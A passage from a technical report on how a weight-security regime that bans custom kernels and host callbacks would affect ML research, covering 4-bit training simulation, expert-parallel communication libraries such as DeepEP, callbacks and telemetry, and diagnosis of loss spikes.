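| 4-bit softmax weights in training | Simulate attention with the full table of scores in memory |

The last method would be practical only for short sequences. Zhang and colleagues also simulated 4-bit attention in 16-bit arithmetic during training, but they used fused Triton kernels that never store the full table. They also needed a custom backward pass, because gradients exploded when they combined a 4-bit forward pass with FlashAttention's standard 16-bit backward pass.

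Hu and colleagues' work shows what a lab might lose when it simulates a new scale format. A scale is never negative, so they turned the unused sign bit in NVFP4's scale into an extra exponent bit, which raises the largest scale from 448 to 61,440. Blackwell does not support this format, so even without a ban they had to simulate it. They wrote a Triton kernel that imitates the order in which Blackwell adds and rounds products. They checked the method by reproducing NVIDIA's existing format, and all 1.29 billion gradients of a test model matched the chip's exactly. They also tried PyTorch's standard multiplication, which a full ban would still allow. Each row below is one run of an 8-billion-parameter model on 189 billion tokens.

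| Format and method | Final training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's NVFP4 recipe on the chip | 2.347 | 2.326 |
| New format, custom simulation | 2.309 | 2.322 |
| New format, standard PyTorch multiplication | 2.316 | 2.329 |

On held-out text, the new format does better than NVIDIA's recipe with the custom simulation but worse with the standard multiplication. The differences are small enough to be chance, but a lab that had only the standard method might have dropped the idea. The runs also ended before 300 billion tokens, the point after which Agrusa and colleagues' model diverged, so the new format's stability in longer runs remains uncertain.

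When Hu and colleagues removed the rotations and the 16-bit layers from NVIDIA's recipe, the model processed 21% more tokens per second on the chip, but its loss spiked repeatedly. With the new format, training stayed stable without the rotations or 16-bit layers.

Slow simulation is a particular problem because short tests can mislead. In Agrusa and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of recipes did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. In Hu and colleagues' test of an 8-billion-parameter model, one GB200 chip processed 3,212 tokens a second with NVIDIA's recipe. At that speed, 32 chips would need at least 17 days to process 150 billion tokens. If 16-bit training takes 1.2 times as long, as with *Dory1.0-4B*, a simulation would need at least 20 days, plus the time for rounding in software.

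## Custom communication between accelerators

A large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which exchange data many times in every step. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, handles most of these exchanges well, so a ban on custom kernels would barely affect them. The main exception is the traffic between experts in a mixture-of-experts model, for which DeepSeek and others have written their own kernels. These kernels are also the hardest to exempt from a ban, because their purpose is to send data from a chip's memory somewhere else.

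### Standard collectives

The way a lab divides the work among chips determines which collectives it needs.

| Form of training | What each chip holds | Collective |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | All the weights and part of the batch | All-reduce: adds up every chip's gradients and gives each chip the total |
| Sharded data parallelism | A slice of the weights and part of the batch | All-gather: gives every chip a layer's full weights. Reduce-scatter: adds up the gradients and gives each chip its own slice |
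| Tensor parallelism | Part of each weight matrix | All-reduce, applied to partial results within a layer |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | All-to-all: each chip sends different data to every other chip |

A common method for all-reduce arranges n chips in a ring and cuts the data into n pieces. In each of the first n − 1 steps, every chip passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. Each chip then holds one finished piece, and another n − 1 steps pass the finished pieces around. In total, each chip sends:

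data sent = 2(n − 1)/n × size of the data

The gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. Each chip sends 28 gigabytes when there are eight chips and 32 gigabytes when there are 1,000, so the amount per chip barely grows as chips are added.

The transfer time depends on the link. *NCCL EP* (Goldman, Boker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, lists the speeds for a cluster of H100 servers. Each GPU can send about 450 gigabytes a second to others in its server over NVLink, NVIDIA's chip-to-chip link, and about 50 gigabytes a second to other servers through a network card. The 28 gigabytes would take 62 milliseconds over NVLink and 560 milliseconds through the network cards. Much of the transfer can happen during the backward pass, which produces gradients layer by layer.

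### Uneven traffic between experts

Standard collectives are less well suited to expert parallelism, because the amount of data sent between any two chips changes with the routing. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026), a study of another NVIDIA communication library, notes that this makes the exchange hard to do efficiently with standard collectives.

A program that uses standard all-to-all first sorts the tokens by destination, then exchanges them, runs the experts, sends the results back and restores the original order. Each token's vector is small. In DeepSeek-V3, it takes 7,168 bytes in 8-bit numbers. If one chip holds popular experts, the others wait for it.

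Plain all-to-all also sends duplicate data over the slow links between servers. Suppose 32 GPUs in four servers hold 256 experts, and each token goes to eight experts at random. On average, six of the eight are on other servers, so six copies cross the network. But those six experts are on only 2.7 servers on average. Sending one copy to each server and duplicating it there would cut network traffic by 55%. For 8,192 tokens per GPU, the transfer would take 3.2 milliseconds instead of 7.0.

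*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's training library, reports that unoptimized expert traffic takes about 20% of training time when all the GPUs share one NVLink network, and 40% to 60% when the traffic crosses between servers.

### How DeepEP works

DeepEP, a library that DeepSeek released in 2025, replaces the sorting and exchanging with two custom kernels, dispatch and combine. Goldman and colleagues describe the version for text generation:

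1. Some threads count the tokens going to each expert, while others pack each token's vector with its position in the batch and any 8-bit scales.
2. The GPU writes each packet directly into a reserved slot in the destination GPU's memory. Within a server it uses NVLink. For other servers, it instructs the network card itself, without involving the host.
3. The sender updates a counter on the receiving GPU to show how many packets it sent.
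4. The receiving GPU copies the tokens into one block per expert, ready for matrix multiplication.
5. After the experts have run, combine sends the outputs back, and the original GPU adds them up using the router's weights.

Training kernels also exploit the difference between fast and slow links. NVIDIA's *Optimizing Communication for Mixture-of-Experts Training with Hybrid Expert Parallel* describes Hybrid-EP, which NVIDIA distributes as a branch of DeepEP. Hybrid-EP sends a token across the network to one GPU in the destination server, and that GPU writes copies to the other GPUs in the server. On the way back, each server adds up its experts' outputs and sends the partial sum. In the backward pass the two operations swap roles, because gradients travel the same routes in reverse.

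The program can do other work during a transfer. If a layer needs 10 milliseconds of arithmetic and 8 of communication, perfect overlap reduces its time from 18 milliseconds to 10. However, a communication kernel occupies some of the GPU's multiprocessors. According to the documentation for DeepSeek's *DeepEP*, communication while training a model like DeepSeek-V3 took 24 multiprocessors with the first version and takes 4 to 6 with the second. An H100 has 132, so the 10 milliseconds of arithmetic would take 12.2 with the first version and at most 10.5 with the second.

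The second version comes close to the hardware's limit. DeepSeek reports dispatch speeds of 90 gigabytes a second on two Hopper servers and 61 on four, but these figures include data that never left its server. Without that data, both speeds are about 45 gigabytes a second, or 90% of what the network card can carry.

### Speed compared with standard all-to-all

The benefit for a whole training run varies widely. The last column of the table shows how long a run that takes 90 days with the custom library would take with standard all-to-all.

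| Custom library | Model and hardware | Speed relative to standard all-to-all | Length of run without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEP (PyTorch) | DeepSeek-V3, B200s | 1.32 times | 119 days |
| DeepEP (Nebius) | DeepSeek-V3, 256 B200s | 1.25 times | 112 days |
| DeepEP (Nebius) | 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 256 B200s | 1.65 times | 148 days |
| Hybrid-EP (NVIDIA) | DeepSeek-V3 with sharded weights, Grace Blackwell | 1.08 times | 97 days |
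| Hybrid-EP (NVIDIA) | Qwen3 235B, Grace Blackwell | 1.05 to 1.10 times | 94 to 99 days |

PyTorch and Nebius, a cloud company, worked together on the DeepEP tests, and Nebius describes its figures as early. The large gains partly reflect a weak baseline. Nebius's DeepSeek-V3 run used only 11% of the chips' peak arithmetic throughput without DeepEP and 14% with it. Nous Research's *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* says the expert-parallel code in TorchTitan, the training framework used in these tests, was "highly unoptimized" when Nous added DeepEP.

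NVIDIA's tests used Megatron Core, which is better tuned, on racks that connect dozens of GPUs by NVLink. A loss of 5% to 10% is therefore a reasonable estimate for a lab with similar racks and good standard software. Clusters that send expert traffic between ordinary servers would probably lose more.

In the same tests, Hybrid-EP trained DeepSeek-V3 14% faster than DeepEP did. If a ban counted Hybrid-EP as a vendor library, a lab could have complied and still trained faster than with DeepEP. But NVIDIA published the result in February 2026, before DeepSeek released DeepEP's second version, which DeepSeek says is up to 1.3 times as fast as the first.

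Labs with other hardware have fewer vendor options. *UCCL-EP* (2025) presents a portable alternative in which the GPU passes short commands to the host processor, which operates the network card. This design works with AMD GPUs and with network cards that a GPU cannot control directly. On InfiniBand, the network in many NVIDIA clusters, UCCL-EP's dispatch time in high-throughput mode was within 5% of DeepEP's. On 128 AMD GPUs, UCCL (2026) reports training up to 45% faster than with RCCL, AMD's counterpart to NCCL, so a 90-day run could take up to 131 days without the custom library.

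### Communication inside kernels with NCCL

NVIDIA has adopted much of this approach. Until version 2.28, only the host could start an NCCL operation. NVIDIA's *Fusing Communication and Compute with New Device API and Copy Engine Collectives* describes the functions added in that version, which programmers can call from inside their own kernels. These functions let a kernel read and write the memory of other GPUs over NVLink, broadcast data through the NVLink switches, and send data to other servers through the network card.

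Later versions added more functions. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.29.7* lists ready-made functions for copying and summing arrays, *NCCL Release 2.30.3* added the ability to fetch data from another server, and *NCCL Release 2.31.2* lets programmers use several of the network functions from CuTe DSL. AMD has added the same interface to RCCL as an experimental feature, according to its *Use the RCCL device API and GIN*.

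A full ban would still forbid researchers from writing their own kernels with these functions, but compilers can use them too. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (Hamidouche, Bachan and colleagues, 2025) lists communication generated by JAX and Triton as one reason for creating the functions. A vetted compiler could therefore produce kernels that send data off the chip, and whoever vets it would have to decide whether to allow this.

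For expert traffic, Goldman and colleagues added dispatch and combine operations to NCCL, adapting DeepEP's kernels for text generation and Hybrid-EP's for training. They packed the buffers more tightly, which cuts buffer memory for text generation about 14-fold with 64 GPUs, 512 experts and eight experts per token. As of March 2026 the addition was experimental. Serving a 30-billion-parameter model was 7% to 10% slower with it than with DeepEP, and NVIDIA had not published training results because it was still optimizing the training kernels.

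DeepSeek has rebuilt DeepEP on NCCL's network functions. A full ban could forbid DeepSeek's version but allow NVIDIA's adaptation of it, even though both use the same vendor code to send data.

DeepEP compiles its kernels when the program runs, so under the SL5 draft a lab would have to compile and sign every version in advance. NCCL updates can also force any lab to compile and sign kernels again. Versions 2.29.7 and 2.30.3 both required recompiling kernels that used the network functions.

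### Why communication kernels are hard to exempt

A reviewer can reject an attention kernel that writes anywhere except its own output, but a communication kernel has to write to other machines. Its destinations change with every batch, so a reviewer cannot compare them with a fixed list. Weights in the traffic would not reveal an attack either, because sharded training routinely sends every weight between chips.

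Host software cannot easily monitor transfers started by a kernel that controls the network card directly. When the host starts each collective, it can log or block the operation, but such a kernel bypasses that check. The host still registers the memory that the network card may use, so a lab could register only small communication buffers. However, a malicious kernel could copy weights into one of those buffers.

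The stakes are high because the links are fast. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and one network card could send all of it in 16 seconds.

Still, moving weights between chips in the same enclave does not leak them, because an attacker must also get them out of the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues propose a hardware limit on how much data can leave per second. Their draft sets no figure, but at 100 kilobytes a second, the same 800 gigabytes would take 93 days to extract. If such a limit works, a lab could more safely allow custom communication inside the enclave.

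### Encrypted links

Thiergart and colleagues also require accelerators to encrypt in hardware everything they send to one another. Custom kernels that communicate over NVLink might need no changes. A kernel would write to another GPU's memory as before, and the chips would encrypt the data on the way.

Transfers between servers would need more work. Today, the network card reads GPU memory directly. Under the draft, a custom dispatch would have to encrypt the tokens into a separate buffer that the card can read. The receiving GPU would then copy the data into private memory, decrypt it and check that nobody had altered it. The counters also need protection, because a false count could make a GPU process tokens that have not arrived.

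The extra copying would take little time. In the earlier example with 8,192 tokens, each GPU sends about 160 megabytes to other servers. Writing and rereading an encrypted copy would take about 0.1 milliseconds on an H100, compared with 3.2 milliseconds for the transfer. It matters more whether the chip can encrypt data as fast as its links can send it.

Encryption would also affect NCCL, because some of its collectives save time by having network switches add up the numbers as they pass through. A switch would need the keys to do this with ordinary encrypted data, so the lab would have to trust the switch as well as the chips.

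Encryption protects data from someone tapping the cable, but it does not make a custom kernel trustworthy, because the kernel's code still determines what is sent.

### Which research could continue

Researchers could still develop new ways of dividing a model among chips, as long as they build them from approved collectives. For example, two improvements to Megatron Core's version of sharded training don't depend on a custom communication kernel. Its developers rearranged the weights to match NCCL's buffers, which cut communication overhead by about 10% when training Llama 3 405B. Registering those buffers with NCCL reduced the number of multiprocessors needed for communication over NVLink from 8–32 to 1–4.

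Some work on compressed gradients would also remain possible. Suppose a lab wants to exchange gradients in 8 bits but add them in 32 bits. It could use all-to-all to give each chip one piece of every chip's gradients, add the pieces with compiled code, round the totals to 8 bits and share them with all-gather. For the 8-billion-parameter model on eight chips, each chip would send 14 gigabytes, half as much as with a 16-bit ring. The extra passes through memory would cancel some of the speed gain.

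Sending only the largest 1% of gradients is harder to rebuild, because each chip selects different ones. At two bytes per value and four for its position, each chip's selection takes 480 megabytes. All-gather would deliver 3.4 gigabytes to each of eight chips, far less than the 28 gigabytes of an ordinary all-reduce. With 64 chips it would deliver 30 gigabytes to each, eliminating almost all the savings. A custom kernel could merge the selections along the way, which would help most when the chips choose many of the same gradients.

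Training across distant sites can work without custom kernels. If each site trains alone for 500 steps between exchanges, traffic falls 500-fold and an ordinary all-reduce is enough. The SL5 draft would still restrict this research, because it confines each enclave to one facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Large transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. The draft gives a speculative example in which sites doing reinforcement learning exchange gradients this way once a day.

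A full ban would block all work on the transfer methods themselves, including kernels like Mixture-of-Kittens that fuse communication with arithmetic. The field is still moving quickly. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (November 2026), for example, tests two new protocols against DeepEP. Labs under a ban would have to wait for NVIDIA to adopt such methods, and NVIDIA's experimental version of DeepEP came about a year after the original.

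## How host callbacks work and what could replace them

Host callbacks send data from a chip to the computer that controls it, whereas communication kernels send data to other chips. Researchers use callbacks mainly to monitor a run. A compiled step can return most of the same information as ordinary outputs, so a ban would barely affect routine monitoring. It would matter more after an unexpected failure, although even then callbacks are of limited use in JAX because a researcher has to add them before compiling the step.

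### Three kinds of JAX callback

JAX's *External callbacks* compares three functions.

| Function | Returns values to the chip | Works when JAX calculates gradients | Guaranteed to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| pure_callback | Yes | Only with a handwritten gradient rule | No |
| io_callback | Yes | Only if its inputs don't affect the gradient calculation | Yes |
| debug.callback | No | Yes | No |

A pure_callback is for functions that only calculate a result. The tutorial uses one to call SciPy, a scientific Python library, for a mathematical function that JAX lacks. The compiler assumes the function has no side effects, so it may run the function twice, or delete the call if nothing uses the result. An io_callback is for functions that have side effects, such as updating a random number generator on the host. The compiler keeps this call even if nothing uses the result.

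A debug.callback is meant to observe the program while disturbing it as little as possible, so JAX may drop, duplicate or reorder the calls. It runs only in the forward pass, so a researcher who wants to print a gradient has to attach a custom backward rule.

When a step needs a result computed on the host, the researcher can often avoid a callback by splitting the step in two and running the host calculation in between.

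### From the chip to a printed line

Suppose a researcher wants to print a layer's output before the activation function, using JAX's debug.print, which is a thin wrapper around debug.callback.

1. During tracing, JAX records a call with the layer's output as its input. The graph holds only a pointer to the Python function, according to NovelAI's *jax-callback*, an alternative callback tool.
2. XLA compiles the call. On a GPU it becomes a custom call, and on a TPU it becomes send and receive operations, as a developer noted in josevalim's GitHub issue *Consider implementing hooks as MLIR/custom calls with enif_send* (2024).
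3. When the step runs, the chip writes the layer's output to memory. Without the print, a fused kernel might have kept it on the chip.
4. On a GPU, the custom call copies the array to the host and then calls the Python function.
5. The function prints the line. This can happen after the compiled step has returned, so a program that needs every message has to wait for them explicitly.

PyTorch's counterpart is the hook, a function that runs before or after a module (a layer or part of one) and can read its inputs and outputs. The compiler generally traces hooks that a researcher installs before compilation. But it never traces into certain modules, and a hook on one of these causes a graph break, in which the compiler splits the graph and runs the module uncompiled. Constable (2023) warns in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* that this could slow some models significantly. By default, the compiled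 program also ignores changes made to hooks after compilation.

A hook made of standard PyTorch operations becomes part of the graph, so a full ban could allow it. A hook that runs arbitrary code is equivalent to a callback. *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins*, a PyTorch forum thread, recommends excluding such a hook from compilation or wrapping its code in a custom operator.

### Data volumes and overhead

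Nobody appears to have published a measurement of callback overhead in a large training run, but the amount of data transferred gives a rough estimate. An H100 usually connects to its host over a PCIe 5.0 link, which carries at most about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction. The last column uses the 800-gigabyte model from the discussion of communication kernels.

| Data sent in each step | Size | Transfer time | Steps needed to send 800 GB |
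|---|---|---|---|
| One 4-byte statistic for each of 64 heads in 80 layers | 20 KB | Under 1 microsecond | 39 million |
| One layer's 16-bit activations for 8,192 tokens at width 8,192 | 134 MB | 2.1 milliseconds | 5,960 |
| The same activations from all 80 layers | 10.7 GB | 168 milliseconds | 75 |

When a callback sends statistics, the fixed delay of making the call matters more than the transfer. Transferring activations takes longer than the extra memory traffic caused by lost fusion. Writing one layer's activations to HBM and reading them back takes about 0.08 milliseconds on an H100, compared with 2.1 milliseconds to send them to the host.

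The most comparable measurements did not use callbacks, but they also suggest that moving data takes much of the time. In an example from JAX, copying arrays of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers onto a GPU took 1.26 milliseconds, while the calculation took 0.485 milliseconds. *Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX* (2026) timed the exchange of data between a CPU program and a JAX kernel, and found that transfers took far longer than rearranging the arrays.

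Callbacks can cause more delay when a program runs on many chips. By default, JAX gathers an array that is spread over several chips before it calls the function, which forces the chips to wait for one another. An option called "partitioned" avoids this by passing each chip's part separately.

A print can also change the problem it was added to investigate. JAX's *Compiled prints and breakpoints* warns that XLA may fuse operations differently when a print is present, which can change the rounding. Callbacks are also unreliable for timing. According to the accepted answer in jaywonchung's *Specifying id_tap dependency without data copy*, a JAX user discussion, a program can make a callback wait for a particular computation only by adding a data dependency and extra copying.

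Host callbacks also slow restarts because, according to JAX's *Persistent compilation cache*, JAX cannot reuse a compiled program from disk if it contains one. NovelAI attributes this to the pointer in the graph. If that pointer changes the compiled program at every restart, a lab following the SL5 draft would have to sign the program again each time.

### What a callback exposes

Callbacks are a security risk because they pass values of the programmer's choice to arbitrary host code during a run. Changing one line of Python is enough to make a callback pass weights instead of activations. The Python function, whose code is not in the graph, could write these values to disk or send them to any machine the host can reach. With pure_callback and io_callback, the function can also send values back, so malicious host code could corrupt the training or control which weights the chip sends next.

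A tool could enforce a ban by rejecting any graph that contains a callback. JAX already runs a similar check when users save a program for later. JAX's *Exporting and serializing staged-out computations* explains that saving fails if the program contains a custom call that is not on a list of stable ones. This check exists for compatibility, and users can switch it off. A version that enforces a ban would have to remove that option.

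Removing callbacks solves only part of the problem, because the training loop on the host is also Python, and it receives everything the compiled step returns. Outputs are safer than callbacks only if a fixed, signed program receives them. Under the SL5 draft, the chip would encrypt the outputs first, so this program would have to run somewhere trusted to hold the decryption key.

### Declared outputs and on-chip statistics

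The simplest substitute is to make the compiled step return more values. Flax, a neural network library for JAX, documents how to do this in *Extracting intermediate values*. The researcher marks a value inside the model with the function "sow", and the wrapper "capture" returns it alongside the loss.

Gradients of intermediate values take an extra step. Flax adds an array of zeros, p, to the intermediate value x. The zeros do not change the loss L, but JAX can differentiate with respect to them:

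∂L(x + p)/∂p = ∂L/∂x, at p = 0

Switching from callbacks to outputs doesn't have to mean rewriting much code. *Logging in JAX* describes lox, a logging library that can either return logged values as outputs or send them to live callbacks.

Memory is the main limit, because every declared output occupies memory until the step ends. The activations in the last row of the table would fill about 13% of an H100's 80 gigabytes. Penzai's *save_intermediates* can save every intermediate value in a model, but its documentation recommends it mainly for small models and small parts of larger ones.

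Copying is less of a problem, since outputs can stay on the chip until the host reads them. The host could check one small error flag after each step and fetch the activations only when the flag is set. A callback inside a conditional branch does much the same without permanently reserving memory for them.

Declared outputs and callbacks both show only the arrays that a researcher chose before compiling the step. To see any other array, the researcher has to change the step, recompile it and hope that the failure recurs. Callbacks are more useful when a step hangs halfway, because a callback might already have reported how far the step got, whereas the step never returns its outputs.

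Reducing an array to a few statistics on the chip saves most of the memory. A compiler can generate code for a maximum, an average or a histogram. However, fused attention keeps its scores on the chip, so its kernel would have to return their maximum. If the kernel doesn't do this, a lab could recompute the scores for a small sample of tokens with standard operations.

A statistic cannot show which tokens produced it. One extreme token and a thousand extreme tokens can give the same maximum. Statistics can also look normal while the model is training incorrectly. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training software, that selected the wrong word embeddings when the model was split across chips. The loss and gradient size stayed close to those of a correct run, and the loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3%.

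### Size-limited telemetry and error flags

Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a running system sends to its operators. A lab could fix the fields in each record and cap its size. Malicious code could still hide four bytes of weights in a field meant for an attention score, but the cap would limit how fast the weights leak. If a step takes 10 seconds, sending 800 gigabytes at 20 kilobytes per step would take 12 years. If 1,000 chips could each send 20 kilobytes per step, it would take four and a half days, so the cap has to apply to all the chips combined. Thiergart and colleagues suggest aggregating results inside the enclave before sending them out, which would help a lab stay under the cap.

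Fixed measurements can add little to training time. *CCL-D* (2026) describes a system that monitors communication between chips to find slow or stalled operations. The system lengthened training by 0.74% for a Llama 3.1 model and 0.95% for BaiLing-80B, which would add 16 to 21 hours to a 90-day run. Recording everything is much harder. *Flare* (2025) reports that PyTorch's profiler, which logs the timing of operations, produced 5.5 gigabytes per step for a 70-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs. The Flare system therefore records only key functions and kernels.

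*EROICA* (2025) compares several monitors on real performance problems and finds that they missed many because their data were incomplete. One recorded GPU kernels but not Python functions, so it could not diagnose a fault in the Python code. These monitors are built to detect slow or stuck runs, and a sudden rise in the loss could involve values that none of them record.

NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* recommends a similar restriction for confidential systems that serve finished models. Under it, operators would see health, throughput, latency and errors, but not prompts, weights or decrypted intermediate data. This information is enough to tell whether the service works, but a training researcher often needs the intermediate data itself.

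An error flag is the smallest kind of telemetry. One bit per layer, or 10 bytes for 80 layers, could show where a value first became infinite or NaN. However, a flag cannot identify the cause, and it misses values that are wrong but finite.

JAX AI Stack's tutorial *Part 2* shows that a debugging flag may reveal little about an error. A small image model's loss became NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). JAX has a flag that detects NaNs and then reruns the function without compiling it to find the operation responsible, but the uncompiled version produced no NaN. The tutorial then uses debug.print to show the two parts of the loss, which were about 2,463 and −8,068 after 300 steps. The negative part should have compared the model's output with pixel values between 0 and 1, but the pixels ran from 0 to 16.

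Under a ban, the function could have returned both parts as outputs, using eight bytes per step. Retraining to get them takes little time for this model but could mean repeating days of work for a frontier model.

### Replaying a saved step

Replay lets a researcher investigate a new question after a failure. The lab regularly saves the weights, optimizer state, data position and random seeds. After a failure, it restores the last save and reruns the same steps with more outputs.

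Saves are too large to make at every step. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two averages for each weight. At 32 bits each, a weight and its averages take 12 bytes, so a save of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 840 gigabytes. If the lab saves every 500 steps, it may have to rerun up to 500 steps to get back to the failure.

A replay with the real weights needs the same protection as the original run. Moving it to a separate machine would make callbacks safe only if that machine could not send data out. Inside the enclave, a lab could instead compile a version of the step with many more declared outputs and keep the results there.

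Some bugs can be found without the real weights. Jiang and colleagues look for them with a smaller model, which a lab could run outside the enclave with callbacks and hooks available. Their tool runs the same training step on several chips and in a trusted single-chip version, then compares the inputs and outputs of each module. To tell bugs from rounding errors, it first runs the trusted version twice, the second time with tiny random changes to the inputs, and measures how much the results differ. It can also give each module identical inputs in both versions, so an error in one layer does not spread to the next. The tool detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM.

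A small model cannot reproduce a failure that depends on what the large model has learned. Even a full replay may not match the original run, because extra outputs can change how XLA fuses operations, just as a print can, and some kernels add numbers in a different order each time. If a faulty chip corrupted a number in the original step, a replay on healthy chips would finish normally, and only a record from the original run could show the corruption.

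## Finding the cause of loss spikes and numerical instability

Replay is most useful after a loss spike, when a lab has to decide whether to restart, change the model or fix its software. Some spikes come from rounding errors inside fused attention kernels. Researchers trace these errors by changing one calculation at a time and checking whether training recovers. Under a full ban, they could do most of this with standard operations, which takes little compute on a small model. On a large model, they could often still find the faulty layer, but they would have to wait for the vendor to repair the kernel.

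### How often training runs spike

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published detailed stability records for six open language models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The team's spike detector compares the loss at each step, y, with the median loss over the latest 1% of the run, m:

z = (y − m) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance between recent losses and their running median. A spike begins when z rises above 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one mild case, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, giving a z of about 15, and training continued unaffected. After some of the worse spikes, the team restarted the run from a checkpoint older than the latest one.

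| Model | Spikes | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion parameters | 67 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7 billion | 226 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 509 | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32 billion | 105 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36 billion, mixture of experts | 33 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375 billion, mixture of experts, first phase | 267 | 29 | 13.8 |
| 375 billion, mixture of experts, second phase | 109 | 11 | 4.6 |

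The largest model had the highest rollback rate, but size doesn't fully explain the differences, since the 7-billion-parameter model had a higher rate than the two mid-sized ones. The largest model's deepest rollback discarded 4,217 training steps, or about 141 billion tokens.

Many labs watch the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, for signs of trouble. In the largest model, it gave almost no warning of spikes. An increase of one standard deviation nearly doubled the odds of a spike within the next ten steps, but the team suspects that this rise is part of the spike itself. Increases did not measurably predict spikes 11 to 100 steps later.

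The team's standard response was to restart from the latest checkpoint, which does not require knowing the cause. Late in the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Six of the restarts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there again. Rolling back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes followed within a thousand steps. The run then restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 before another rollback got it past them.

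A ban would not affect any of this, because the monitor uses only the loss. Researchers could also still replay a spike with extra outputs to examine it more closely, which is well suited to one that recurs 38 steps after a save.

### Tracing a failure to one rounding error

*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) traces a training failure to its cause. For more than two years, users of nanoGPT, a small open-source training program, had reported that GPT-2 models could suddenly fail when trained in 16 bits with FlashAttention. Qiu and Yao reproduced the failure on four A100 GPUs, using a 12-layer model and sequences of 1,024 tokens. The loss exploded after several thousand steps. They had recorded the order of the training batches, so every later run could use the same data.

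FlashAttention's backward pass computes one number per token, δ, by multiplying the attention output, O, by its gradient, dO, element by element and summing the products. The experiments narrowed the fault down to rounding in O, which makes δ wrong. The table lists the experiments in order.

| Experiment | Result | Under a full ban |
|---|---|---|
| Process the whole sequence at once instead of in tiles | Failed | Only in slow, unfused form |
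| Measure how strongly each layer's weights can amplify an input | Layer 2 stood out | Allowed |
| Use FlashAttention in layer 2 only | Failed | Forbidden, but a lab could test a vendor's fused kernel this way |
| Use standard attention in layer 2 only | Stable | Allowed with a vendor kernel in the other layers |
| Calculate δ from the softmax weights instead of O | Stable | Only in slow form |
| Recompute O in 32 bits during the backward pass | Stable | Only in slow form |
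| Keep O in 32 bits from the forward pass | Stable | Only in slow form, unless the vendor kernel offers it |
| Keep O in 32 bits for six of the twelve heads | Stable | Only in slow form for those heads |
| Multiply the softmax weights by the values in 32 bits | Stable | Only in slow form |
| Change the softmax inside the fused kernel | Stable | Forbidden |

The slow forms are ordinary PyTorch code that stores the full table of scores and uses a gradient rule the researcher writes in standard operations. Qiu and Yao worked similarly. After ruling out tiling, they used the untiled version for all their other diagnostic tests.

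The error begins when two or more scores in the same row tie for the highest. After the kernel subtracts the highest score, each tied token gets a weight of exactly 1, so its value enters the sum unchanged. The 16-bit format stores seven fraction bits. When the sum of two such values needs an eighth, it lies halfway between two 16-bit numbers. Halfway cases normally round up about as often as down, but here small contributions from other tokens push the sum just past the midpoint, and they tend to push it in the same direction.

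In Qiu and Yao's example, the exact sum is −4.70399. The nearest 16-bit numbers are −4.6875 and −4.71875, with a midpoint of −4.703125, so the sum rounds to −4.71875 and becomes too negative by 0.015. In the affected features almost all the values were negative, so these errors accumulated. The gradient dO was negative in the same features, which made δ too large. For the query weights, the resulting gradient error is a sum over tokens:

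error = α Σ (δ₁₆ − δ₃₂) × (PK)ᵀX

Here α is the factor 1/√d that scales the scores, δ₁₆ and δ₃₂ are the 16-bit and 32-bit results, PK is the token's average key, and X is the token's input to the layer. The products (PK)ᵀX were similar across tokens and training steps, and the δ errors were mostly positive, so the errors kept pushing the weights in one direction until the loss exploded.

The fix changes the number that the softmax subtracts when the highest score r occurs more than once. The kernel then subtracts 2r if r is positive and nothing if r is negative, so every weight is below 1. The final division still gives the same answer in exact arithmetic. With this change, the model trained stably for 600,000 steps. FlexAttention could not express the fix, because its score function receives one score at a time and cannot change what the template subtracts.

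### When the slow method becomes impractical

Memory was not a problem at this size. With 32 sequences per GPU, a table of 32-bit scores takes 1.6 gigabytes per layer, or 19 gigabytes for all twelve layers, and each A100 had 80 gigabytes.

K2-Horizon's largest model has 48 query heads, or six per GPU if eight GPUs shared them. For a single sequence, one layer's table would take 1.6 gigabytes per GPU at 8,192 tokens, 26 gigabytes at 32,768 and 412 gigabytes at 131,072. The H200 chips the team used have 141 gigabytes each. Processing the sequence in pieces would save memory but slow the method further.

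*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured the slowdown on a 450-million-parameter model with sequences of 4,096 tokens. Unfused 32-bit attention in all 24 layers made each training step 3.2 times as long. The paper's own fused 32-bit kernel, which a full ban would forbid, made each step 1.33 times as long. If every layer contributes equally, unfused attention in just one layer would make each step only 9% longer.

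The reruns also take more compute as models grow. Repeating 4,000 steps of K2-Horizon's largest model would take roughly 13 hours on 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak rate, even with fast attention. These figures suggest that a lab could run Qiu and Yao's whole sequence of tests on models of up to perhaps a billion parameters with short sequences. For a frontier model, it would have to limit the slow method to a few suspect layers or a short replay.

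### Errors that small models do not reveal

Chen, Dong and colleagues investigated a failure that produced no invalid numbers. Their 450-million-parameter model trained normally with FlashAttention-3 for 25 billion tokens, then its gradient norm grew a thousandfold and its loss rose.

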